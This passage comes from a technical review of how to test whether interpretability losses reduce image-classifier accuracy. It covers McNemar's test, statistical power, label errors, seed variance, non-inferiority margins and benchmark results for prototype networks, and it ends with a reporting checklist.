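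Separately trained networks are rarely that similar. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random choices. A single network's test error was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the share of test images on which the two networks gave different answers. For an error of about 5%, that suggests between 390 and 510 disagreements in 10,000 images. Some of these would be images that both networks got wrong in different ways, which aren't discordant, so a discordant count of around 300 is plausible and 75 is not.

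This is only a rough guide, because Jiang and colleagues didn't test Fashion-MNIST. They attribute the pattern to good calibration, meaning that the probabilities averaged over many runs match how often the answers are right. Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. Ignesti and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing the two discordant counts or, better, each network's prediction for every test image.

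For Batch-CAM's one-image gain on MNIST, the exact p-value is 1, however many discordant images there are.

Readers can apply the same limits to other papers. With a ResNet-152 backbone, ProtoPNet misidentified about 203 more birds than its baseline. Even if the two networks shared no errors, about 2,350 images would be discordant and z would be 4.2, so the gap is significant whatever the missing counts are. By contrast, Jiao and colleagues found that ResNet-50 classified 60 fewer ImageNet images correctly, a drop that is significant only if at most 937 of the 50,000 images (1.9%) are discordant. So few discordant images are unlikely for networks that misclassify almost 20% of the images, unless the networks are nearly identical.

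### How many test images are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Let δ be the true difference in accuracy and d the share of images that are discordant. For 80% power at the 5% level, McNemar's test needs about

$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

test images. Suppose an interpretability loss lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and 5% of images are discordant. Then δ = 0.003, d = 0.05, and n is about 43,600. Since δ² is tiny compared with d, the formula is close to 7.85 d/δ². A difference half as large needs four times as many images.

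The table applies the same assumption of 5% discordant images to four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Test images | Power to detect 0.3 points | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 5,794 | 17% | 0.82 points |
| Stanford Cars | 8,041 | 22% | 0.70 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 27% | 0.63 points |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 85% | 0.28 points |

Only ImageNet might be large enough to detect a 0.3-point difference in accuracy. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. The other 15% were discordant, and at that rate detecting a 0.3-point difference takes about 130,800 images. Two networks with the same architecture should be discordant on fewer images, but ImageNet's 50,000 images are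 enough only if the rate is no more than 5.7%.

The table omits MNIST because each network makes only about 29 errors, too few for 5% of the images to be discordant. With 30 discordant images, a new loss would need a net gain of about 15 images for 80% power, which means removing about half of the remaining errors.

Small test sets also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. On Fashion-MNIST with 500 discordant images, one network must classify at least 44 more images correctly than the other, a gap of 0.44 percentage points, for the difference to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by about 47% or more. On CUB-200-2011, the smallest significant difference is 0.59 points, about twice that true difference. In a worked example, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates a power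 of about 25% with 500 test items and nearly 80% with 2,000. With 2,000 items, significant results overstate the true difference by only about 10% on average.

### Wrong labels

When a classifier's accuracy is near 100%, most of its remaining errors may be due to wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag test images that might be mislabeled, then had five online workers check each image. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this rule, 15 labels (0.15%) were wrong in MNIST's test set, 54 (0.54%) in CIFAR-10's and 2,916 (5.83%) in ImageNet's validation set. The true numbers are probably higher, since the workers saw only flagged images.

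Up to 15 of the ConvNeXt baseline's 29 errors on MNIST could be correct answers, because people rejected the labels of 15 test digits. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 errors. A network with 13 errors must have matched the rejected label on at least two of those 15 digits. Above this accuracy, a higher score may mean worse digit recognition.

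ImageNet has far more wrong labels than Northcutt and colleagues found. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel the whole validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. The number of wrong labels depends on who does the relabelling. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 11.1% of labels were wrong according to the new annotations and 15.7% according to an earlier set. The two sets of annotations agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

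Many wrong labels don't affect a paired comparison. Guo found that all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong on the same 1,892 ImageNet images, and that 61% of those with a clear annotation had wrong labels. These images lower the accuracy of any two of the classifiers equally, so McNemar's test excludes them. Wrong labels do harm on discordant images, where only one of the two networks is marked right, because a network that names the true object is marked wrong. If just nine of the Fashion-MNIST images on which only Batch-CAM was marked right had wrong labels, and the baseline had named the true object, Batch-CAM's gain of 17 images would become a loss of one.

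No one seems to have published a comparable count of wrong labels in Fashion-MNIST's test set. Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, checked 180 suspicious images from its training set and found that 64 had wrong labels. Training and test images have the same source, so the test set probably has similar errors.

Label errors can also favour one kind of network. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and gave the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels didn't change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but the differences between those models were often much larger than the effect of an interpretability loss. A researcher who finds a small difference can look at the discordant images, since there are usually only a few hundred. Whoever reviews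 them shouldn't know which network gave which answer.

### Near-duplicates

Some test images are nearly identical to training images, so a network can classify them correctly by memorising the training images. Geier (2019), in *Training on test data*, removed 598 such images (5.98%) from Fashion-MNIST's test set, and the accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. These drops are more than twice Batch-CAM's gain. However, Geier tested no neural networks, and his criteria were loose enough to include different products that look alike. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had duplicates in the training set.

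A near-duplicate that both networks classify correctly doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. But a network trained with an interpretability loss that discourages memorising could misclassify some near-duplicates without being any less accurate on new images. Repeating McNemar's test without the near-duplicates would show whether they explain the difference.

### Years of reuse

Researchers have used MNIST for more than two decades, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* mentions more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10. The bias from choosing models on the test set can build up from one paper to the next. A p-value doesn't account for this bias, because it is calculated as if the test images had no influence on either network.

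Yadav and Bottou tested for overfitting to the official MNIST test set by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the dataset's creators never released. The error rate of a ResNet-18 was 0.41% on the official test set and 0.51% on the new digits, and that of a VGG-11 rose from 0.37% to 0.53%. The ResNet-18 increase is ten more errors per 10,000 images, ten times the gain that Ignesti and colleagues report on MNIST. Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because the official digits could also be slightly easier for every network.

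The ranking of models was almost the same on the new digits, and other studies also suggest that reusing a test set does limited damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one test set before being ranked on another. Mania and colleagues suggest that similarity between models helps explain this. Pairs of the 66 ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Similar models tend to get the same images right by luck, so trying many of them inflates the best score less than trying equally many unrelated ones.

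Comparing two classifiers image by image can also help detect a small difference in accuracy. Yadav and Bottou give the example of two classifiers that make 200 and 170 errors on the same 10,000 images. The second is right on 40 images that the first gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the first gets right. The difference would remain significant even after a correction for 4,545 such comparisons.

When models are almost equally accurate, the best one can differ between test sets. When Yadav and Bottou varied the width of a simple network, the best width was 700 units on the official digits and 1,100 on the new ones. Networks with 300 to 1,100 units all performed about equally well, and the differences between them on the official test set were not significant in a paired test.

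## Handling repeated runs, many variants and claims of no loss

A paired test on one test set can support a claim about two trained networks, but a claim that an interpretability loss preserves accuracy is usually about a training method. Comparing methods requires training networks several times with each method and counting each run as one observation.

Papers sometimes mix up these two claims. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) compares leukaemia detectors. The researchers trained three deep networks with three random seeds each (a seed is a number that sets the random choices in training). They averaged the main results over the seeds but ran their pairwise tests on a single seed, so the tests compare individual networks.

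Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated analyses that resample the test images but treat the trained networks as fixed. When results varied substantially between seeds, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the intervals still left out the variation between runs.

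### How much accuracy varies between runs

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The best run was 1.82 points more accurate than the worst, a gap large enough to be mistaken for a real improvement. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a similar network 60,000 times. The table shows accuracies and standard deviations from these and other large sets of runs.

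| Network and dataset | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | Picard |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | Picard |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 94.42 | 0.15 | Jordan |
| Very small network, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 48.7 | 1.36 | Knopov and Shvai |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 71.0 | 0.12 | Jordan |
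| Pretrained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | Picard |

For well-trained networks on these benchmarks, the standard deviation across runs is 0.1 to 0.2 points. It can be much larger when training images are scarce. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports about 3 points for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a small set of object images, over 8 runs and again over 80.

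A run that scores well on the test set is usually no better on other images. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into halves and picked the quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half. On the second half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points. The explanation is that each network gets some borderline images right and others wrong, almost independently. If a fraction ε_i of runs misclassify image i, the variance of test accuracy between runs is then

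$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For example, suppose every run gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and has an even chance on each of the other 1,000. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs is then √250 images, or 0.16 points, although all the networks are equally good. In Jordan's experiment, the formula predicted 0.145 points and the measured value was 0.149. The estimated spread in accuracy on the whole population of similar images was 0.033 points.

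Other measures can vary between runs even when accuracy is stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness, which measures how often a network's answer provably stays the same when the image changes slightly. Researchers should therefore measure interpretability, as well as accuracy, on every run.

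### What should vary between runs

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variation in five tasks, including image classification with a VGG11 network. They changed one source at a time, and changed each source within training 200 times. Resampling the training and test data had the largest effect. Changing the initial parameters generally produced less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the training images had about the same effect as changing the initial parameters, as did repeating the search for good settings, such as the learning rate.

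Many researchers tune their settings once and then vary only the initial parameters. This leaves every run with the same data split and the same lucky or unlucky settings. If k runs each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, their mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The second term does not shrink to zero as k grows. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand runs give a less precise mean than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the initial parameters gave, at best, the precision of about two full repeats, however many runs they added. Varying everything except the tuning gave the precision of between 2 and 100 full repeats, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning for every run.

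Using the same seed for the baseline and the new method doesn't make the two runs a matched pair. Jordan multiplied one parameter by 1.001 early in training and compared the resulting network with the unaltered one. Their predictions differed on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as for two networks trained with entirely different seeds (5.19%). An interpretability loss changes far more than one parameter in the first training step.

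Starting every run from the same pretrained backbone also hides some of the variation between runs. Picard's ImageNet runs all did this, and he suspects that they understate the true spread. The same is probably true of runs of most prototype networks.

### Welch's test on ProtoPNet

Welch's t-test compares the mean accuracy of two methods without assuming that their runs vary equally. With n_A and n_B runs, mean accuracies x̄_A and x̄_B, and standard deviations s_A and s_B, it computes

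$$t=\frac{\bar x_A-\bar x_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}},\qquad
\nu=\frac{\big(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\big)^2}{\dfrac{s_A^4}{n_A^2(n_A-1)}+\dfrac{s_B^4}{n_B^2(n_B-1)}}$$

The degrees of freedom ν determine how large t must be for significance at the 5% level. With many runs, the threshold is about 2. With three runs per method, ν lies between 2 and 4 and the threshold is between 2.8 and 4.3, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

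For DenseNet-121, Chen and colleagues report 80.2 ± 0.2% for ProtoPNet and 80.5 ± 0.1% for the baseline. The standard error of the difference is √(0.04/3 + 0.01/3) = 0.13 points, so |t| = 0.3/0.13 = 2.3. This is below the threshold of 3.2 for ν = 2.9, so the difference is not significant. The table shows the test results for all six backbones.

| Backbone | Difference (points) | Size of t | ν | p | 95% interval |
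|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | +1.5 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 0.0008 | +1.0 to +2.0 |
| VGG19 | +2.9 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 0.002 | +2.1 to +3.7 |
| ResNet-34 | −3.1 | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.001 | −3.8 to −2.4 |
| ResNet-152 | −3.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 0.0004 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.10 | −0.7 to +0.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | −2.1 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 0.001 | −2.7 to −1.5 |

Three runs are clearly enough to detect differences of 2 or 3 points between networks this stable, but they can't settle the DenseNet-121 result. Because the published figures are rounded, t could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.4, and the highest value would be significant.

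If both methods have a true standard deviation of 0.2 points, three runs of each method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 points. With ten runs of each, the difference detectable at the same rate falls to about 0.27 points. Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the spread, since a measured standard deviation of 0.2 points is compatible with a true value from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

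Welch's test treats the test images as fixed. A method may suit these particular 5,794 bird photographs slightly better than new ones, and more training runs can't reveal this. Knopov and Shvai describe a two-level bootstrap that accounts for variation in both the training runs and the test images. Each round draws runs with replacement within each method, draws one sample of test images that all the runs share, and computes the difference in mean accuracy. In their simulations with large seed variance, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 84% of the time with two runs per method, but 94–95% with five to eight.

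### The best of several variants

The bias from reporting the best of several variants depends on how many there are and how much accuracy varies between runs. If the accuracies of k equally good variants vary independently around the same mean with standard deviation σ, the highest lies above that mean by an average of

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This equals 0.56σ for two variants, 0.85σ for three and 1.27σ for six. With an assumed seed deviation of 0.1 points, the best of six gains 0.13 points from selection alone.

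For Batch-CAM with ResNet18 on Fashion-MNIST, the true standard deviation across seeds may be closer to 0.15 points. Jordan found that value on CIFAR-10, with the same number of test images and nearly the same accuracy. Selecting the best result would then add 0.19 points on average, more than the reported gain of 0.17.

Chance could also explain how often a Batch-CAM variant beats the baseline. If the baseline and the six variants are equally good, the baseline has a one-in-seven chance of scoring highest. At least one variant would then beat it in about 5.1 of the six combinations of network and dataset on average, and this happened in five.

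Selection can happen without anyone planning it. Picard points out that researchers who adjust a model by trial and error are also sampling seeds, and that journals and conferences then favour the highest scores.

Choosing the variant on validation images avoids this bias. The researcher picks the variant with the best validation accuracy, retrains it and the baseline with new seeds, and compares only these two on the test set. A small validation set may lead to a poor choice, but it won't inflate the test result.

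Researchers who want to draw conclusions about every variant need a correction for multiple tests. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%. Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
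3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

For ProtoPNet's six backbones, Holm's correction gives thresholds of 0.0083, 0.010, 0.0125, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The five smallest p-values are all 0.002 or lower and pass, while DenseNet-121 fails with a p-value of 0.10. For Batch-CAM's 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0014 to pass. The correction limits false positives but doesn't shrink the estimates, so the measured gain of the best variant is still likely to be too high.

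### Testing a claim of no loss

Researchers who study interpretability losses often want to show that accuracy did not fall, but a nonsignificant difference does not prove this, because an experiment with low statistical power can miss a real loss. With 500 test images, of which 15% are discordant (only one of the two models classifies them correctly), a measured loss of 3 points is not significant.

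A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new method. The researcher first fixes a margin m, the largest loss that will still count as preserving accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the new method is worse by at least m. Let Δ̂ be the measured accuracy of the new method minus that of the baseline. At the 5% level, the new method passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies above −m:

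$$\hat\Delta-1.645\,\mathrm{SE}>-m$$

Suppose a network with an interpretability loss is 0.3 points less accurate than the baseline on CUB-200-2011's 5,794 test images, and 15% of the images are discordant. The standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{5{,}794}}=0.51\text{ points}$$

The lower bound is −0.30 − 1.645 × 0.51 = −1.14 points. The network fails with a margin of 1 point and passes with a margin of 1.5 points. McNemar's test gives p = 0.56 for the same data, so a paper could truthfully report no significant loss even though the data can't rule out a loss of more than a point.

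The CUB-200-2011 test set is small for testing claims of no loss. With 15% discordant images, a network exactly as accurate as the baseline would pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin only about 63% of the time. An 80% pass rate would require about 9,300 test images, or about 37,000 with a 0.5-point margin.

For a claim about methods, the standard error comes from repeated runs, and a critical value from the t distribution replaces 1.645. ProtoPNet with DenseNet-121 has a lower bound of −0.61 points, so it would meet a 1-point margin but not a 0.5-point one. This bound accounts only for variation between training runs tested on the same photographs. Including variation between photographs would lower it.

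Chen and colleagues called ProtoPNet's accuracy comparable with the baseline's without saying how large a difference they would allow. For ResNet-152, the worst case, to count as comparable, the allowed difference would have to be more than 4.1 points, which few users of a bird classifier would accept.

The margin should be the smallest loss that would change someone's decision. A hospital might tolerate a drop of 0.5 points in accuracy in exchange for explanations that doctors can check, while a company that sorts holiday photographs might tolerate 2 points. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to support a claim of no loss. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that they chose the margin in their main case study at the analysis stage, and they treat the case as an illustration.

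A difference can be real and still fall within the margin. In one of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, on a language task, two learning rates differed by 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The difference was clearly not zero but was well within the 1-point margin. Their equivalence test also requires that the new method not be better by more than the margin. An interpretability loss that raises accuracy does no harm, so it is enough to test that accuracy does not fall by more than the margin.

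### How many runs a claim of no loss needs

Knopov and Shvai derive the number of runs needed for an equivalence test. Adapted to the one-sided non-inferiority test, with a standard deviation of s between runs and 80% power, their formula gives

$$n\ge\frac{2s^2(1.645+0.842)^2}{m^2}\approx\frac{12.4\,s^2}{m^2}$$

runs per method if the two methods are equally accurate. With s = 0.2 points, a margin of 0.2 points needs 13 runs per method and a margin of 0.1 points needs 50. If the new method really loses half the margin, the requirement is four times as high. For a margin of 0.5 points, the formula gives only two runs, but Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five because the formula is unreliable below that.

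Two or three runs are rarely enough to show equivalence within a narrow margin. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment with two runs per method. The methods' scores differed by 0.006, less than the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed (p = 0.33). Given the spread between runs, the test had only about a 3% chance of succeeding even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would have required 12 runs per method.

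*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) handles such a case well. It compares three versions of an image classifier over three seeds. Their mean accuracies range from 85.13% to 85.27%. The 95% interval for one difference runs from −1.79 to +1.72 points, and the paper states that it does not claim the versions are equivalent.

A small pilot can be used to estimate s, but the estimate is often too low. When Knopov and Shvai used five-run pilots to plan experiments with 80% power, the actual power was only 60–66%. Using the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance raised it to 78–80%, but required about 50% more runs.

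A small number of runs can also miss occasional training failures. If one seed in 20 produces a very poor network, five runs will contain no failure 77% of the time, and the method may appear to preserve accuracy despite a serious average loss. Researchers should report the accuracy of every run and how often training fails, as well as the mean.

### How published comparisons measure up

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed their method outperformed others. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported their conclusions with significance tests. The median classification test set had 500 images, and the typical gain in accuracy was 1 point.

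For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58% of them. Confirming a 1-point gain would take a test set at least eight times larger than the median. These results do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The estimates also depend on how often two models are right on the same images, which the papers didn't report. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other data, and their conclusion held over a range of values. The calculation covers only chance variation in the test images, so variation between training runs would add further doubt.

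Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. These included fixing a single seed so that others could replicate the result, and varying only the seed and comparing methods by the resulting scores. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting. Jordan's results suggest that this would barely help in standard image training, where a lucky seed's advantage doesn't carry over to new images. It could help when training is unstable, as with one large language model whose true accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs.

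The usual ways of comparing methods also perform poorly in simulations. Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing single runs produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Requiring the difference between 50-run averages to exceed a fixed threshold, based on the size of typical published gains, produced few false positives but missed about 90% of improvements. They recommend estimating how often the new method beats the old one across random splits and seeds, with a confidence interval. This approach missed about 30% and produced false positives about 5% of the time.

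Studies of interpretability losses vary widely in the number of runs per setting, from one for Batch-CAM to 30 for Tao and Shokri.

### A reporting checklist

- State whether the claim is about two trained networks or two training methods.
- For a claim of no loss, give the margin, the reason for it and when it was fixed.
- List the accuracy of every run, including failures, and what varied between runs.
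- Say how many variants and settings were tried, and which images decided the choice.
- Give the difference in accuracy with a confidence interval, and say whether it covers new training runs, new test images or both.
- Correct for multiple tests if more than one comparison supports the claim.
- Publish each network's prediction for every test image, so that others can count the discordant ones.
- Report the interpretability measure for the same runs as the accuracy.

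## Checking whether the result holds on harder images

A loss that preserves accuracy on one benchmark, even over many runs, may still lower it on another. Most experiments on interpretability losses use datasets with at most 200 classes, in which each image shows one fairly large object. Photographs from streets, hospitals or wildlife cameras differ from these images in several ways, and each difference is a problem for only some losses.

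### What makes a task harder

With more classes, each image has more classes it could easily be mistaken for, so a loss that removes a little useful information changes more predictions. Prototype networks also become unwieldy. ProtoPNet has 400,000 final-layer weights for 200 bird species and would need 10 million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with ten prototypes per class.

Varied scales make matching harder for part prototypes because each prototype describes a patch of fixed size. On a 7 × 7 grid over a 224-pixel image, one cell is 32 pixels wide. A bird's head that fills one cell in one photograph fills about nine when the camera is three times closer. A cell that then covers only the eye may not match a prototype learned from whole heads. Varied poses are a bigger problem for the class-average template, which assumes a single pose.

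When a picture shows several objects, a single mask isn't enough. If the mask of a street scene covers both a dog and a bicycle, the network can use the dog as evidence for "bicycle" without penalty. Rao and colleagues therefore give each class its own mask, combining all the boxes for that class. Computing a separate saliency map for every class would slow training, so they pick one of the classes present in each image at random and apply the loss only to that class. The VinDr-CXR sweep also kept the boxes for each abnormality separate.

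Small evidence regions can disappear when the training program shrinks the mask to a coarse grid. On a 7 × 7 grid, a beak 16 pixels wide and 16 high covers a quarter of one cell, so that cell gets the value 0.25. If the program then rounds values to 0 or 1, the beak disappears from the mask, and the loss penalises saliency on the beak instead of favouring it. Larger images or an earlier layer give a finer grid but take more computation.

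Distribution shift needs its own test set, because a loss can lower accuracy on familiar images and raise it on shifted ones.

### Prototype heads on ImageNet

Janusz and colleagues (February 2026) provide the most direct comparison between birds and ImageNet. Their method, ProtoQuant, trains only a codebook and a head on a frozen backbone, so the comparison does not test a loss applied to the whole network. The table also includes InfoDisent, a 2024 method that adds prototypes to a frozen backbone. Accuracies are in per cent, with the change from the baseline in brackets.

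| Images | Backbone | Baseline | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 77.86 (−2.99) | 67.80 (−13.05) |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.87 (−1.27) | 82.80 (−1.34) |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 80.13 (−0.57) | 79.20 (−1.50) |
| CUB-200-2011 | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 82.5 (−2.0) | 83.0 (−1.5) |
| CUB-200-2011 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 87.6 (−0.8) | 84.1 (−4.3) |
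| CUB-200-2011 | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 86.9 (0.0) | – |

ResNet-50 is the only backbone that appears with both datasets. With it, ProtoQuant lost 3.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 2.0 on birds, increasing errors by 16% and 13% respectively. The other rows pair a large network on ImageNet with a smaller one from the same family on birds, so differences between the datasets could come from the images, the backbone or both. Still, on both datasets, ProtoQuant lost the most accuracy with the ResNet, less with the ConvNeXt and the least with the transformer.

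A transformer may lose so little accuracy because each of its patch vectors already contains information from the whole image. That would help accuracy but make the explanation less local. In a test that altered only the pixels outside a prototype's highlighted region, the region moved further with DeiT-Small (20.3 on a scale from 0 to 100) than with ConvNeXt-Tiny (11.7).

The smallest ImageNet gap, 0.57 points or 285 images, is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. Even if exactly one of the two networks were right on 15% of the images, the gap would be 3.3 standard errors. ProtoQuant needs patch vectors, so Janusz and colleagues first replaced ViT-B/16's usual summary vector with an average over patches and fine-tuned the network. The original network scored 81.07%, so the total loss for ViT-B/16 is slightly larger, at 0.94 points.

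InfoDisent shows that results on birds may not predict results on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, it beat ProtoQuant by half a point on birds but trailed it by ten points on ImageNet. Part of the ImageNet gap may come from the pretrained network InfoDisent started with. Pretrained ResNet-50 networks vary in accuracy, and the one in the CGC experiments scored only 76.13% on ImageNet. If InfoDisent started from a similar network, it lost about 8 points instead of 13, still far more than on birds.

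The ProtoQuant figures also come from the full codebook, whose explanations can be long. When Janusz and colleagues limited each bird species to its ten highest-weighted prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Fine-tuning the codes as well brought it back to 86.1%. They report no such test on ImageNet, where their rule of thumb of ten codes per class gives a codebook of about 10,000 codes. A version with explanations short enough to read could lose more accuracy there than the table shows.

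Among prototype networks with trainable backbones, OPAL lost 0.6 points on ImageNet and PIP-Net about 6 on PartImageNet.

### Attention alignment on ImageNet

Few attention-alignment studies use the full ImageNet, and their results are mixed. With ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 1.1 points with the ClickMe maps but fell by 1.5 with CGC and by 0.1 with the region-ordering loss of Jiao and colleagues.

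Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned vision transformers that were already trained, which takes less compute than training from scratch. Their loss moves the saliency from the background to the foreground. They compared masks drawn by people with masks from an unsupervised method that locates objects. After fine-tuning, the saliency maps matched the objects' outlines better for all the transformers they tried. They also show examples of images that the original network misclassified because of the background and the fine-tuned network classified correctly. They tested the networks on synthetic pictures in which the object changes position, angle or size, which covers two of the difficulties that small benchmarks leave out.

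There is some evidence that these losses can work with 1,000 classes, but hardly any that a particular accuracy gain on a small dataset persists at that scale. The main exception is the ClickMe study, where the gain shrank on the full dataset.

### Three prototype networks on four datasets

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 × 7 grid. ProtoPool is a variant of ProtoPNet whose classes share prototypes. They used four datasets, including the usual birds and cars. The third, NICO, has ten kinds of animal, and they used colour to split it so that the test backgrounds differ from the training ones. In the fourth, AwA2, the network predicts 49 visible attributes of an animal, such as stripes, instead of one class.

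They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into four folds. They trained each network four times, using a different fold for validation each time. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation in per cent.

| Network | CUB-200-2011 | Stanford Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 82.6 ± 1.1 | 90.0 ± 1.3 | 43.9 ± 3.0 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 83.3 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.9 | 46.3 ± 6.5 |
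| PIP-Net | 74.0 ± 0.6 | 85.8 ± 0.3 | 91.4 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 2.7 |

Schlinge and colleagues deliberately trained each network with a suboptimal procedure to see whether it would stay interpretable, and they expected lower accuracy. On birds and cars, their ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5–10% below the original reports, which they attribute partly to shorter prototype vectors. PIP-Net scored 8% below its original report, and they think the main reason is that the original version uses a much finer 28 × 28 grid. They tuned the learning rates on every dataset but kept the loss weights from the original papers.

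The comparison doesn't include an ordinary ResNet-50, so it can rank the three networks but can't show how much accuracy any of them loses. A baseline from another paper wouldn't help because the training differs too much.

The ranking of the three methods is only partly stable across datasets. PIP-Net came first on all four, but ProtoPNet beat ProtoPool by 2.9 points on birds and lost to it on cars. On NICO, all three were within 1.5 points of one another. The 90% accuracy there is weak evidence that prototype networks cope well with new backgrounds, because ten kinds of animal are easy to tell apart and there is no second test set with familiar backgrounds for comparison. Pruning the ProtoPNet prototypes that seemed to match background left accuracy on NICO almost unchanged, at 90.2%.

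The AwA2 accuracies probably understate how well the networks perform. All three have F1 scores between 91.7% and 94.5%. Accuracy here presumably counts a picture as correct only when all 49 attributes are right, so a few errors per hundred attributes can lower it sharply. PIP-Net leads ProtoPNet by 18.5 points in accuracy but only 2.7 points in F1. On pictures with several labels, the choice of measure can affect the results more than the choice of loss does.

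### When a clue stops working

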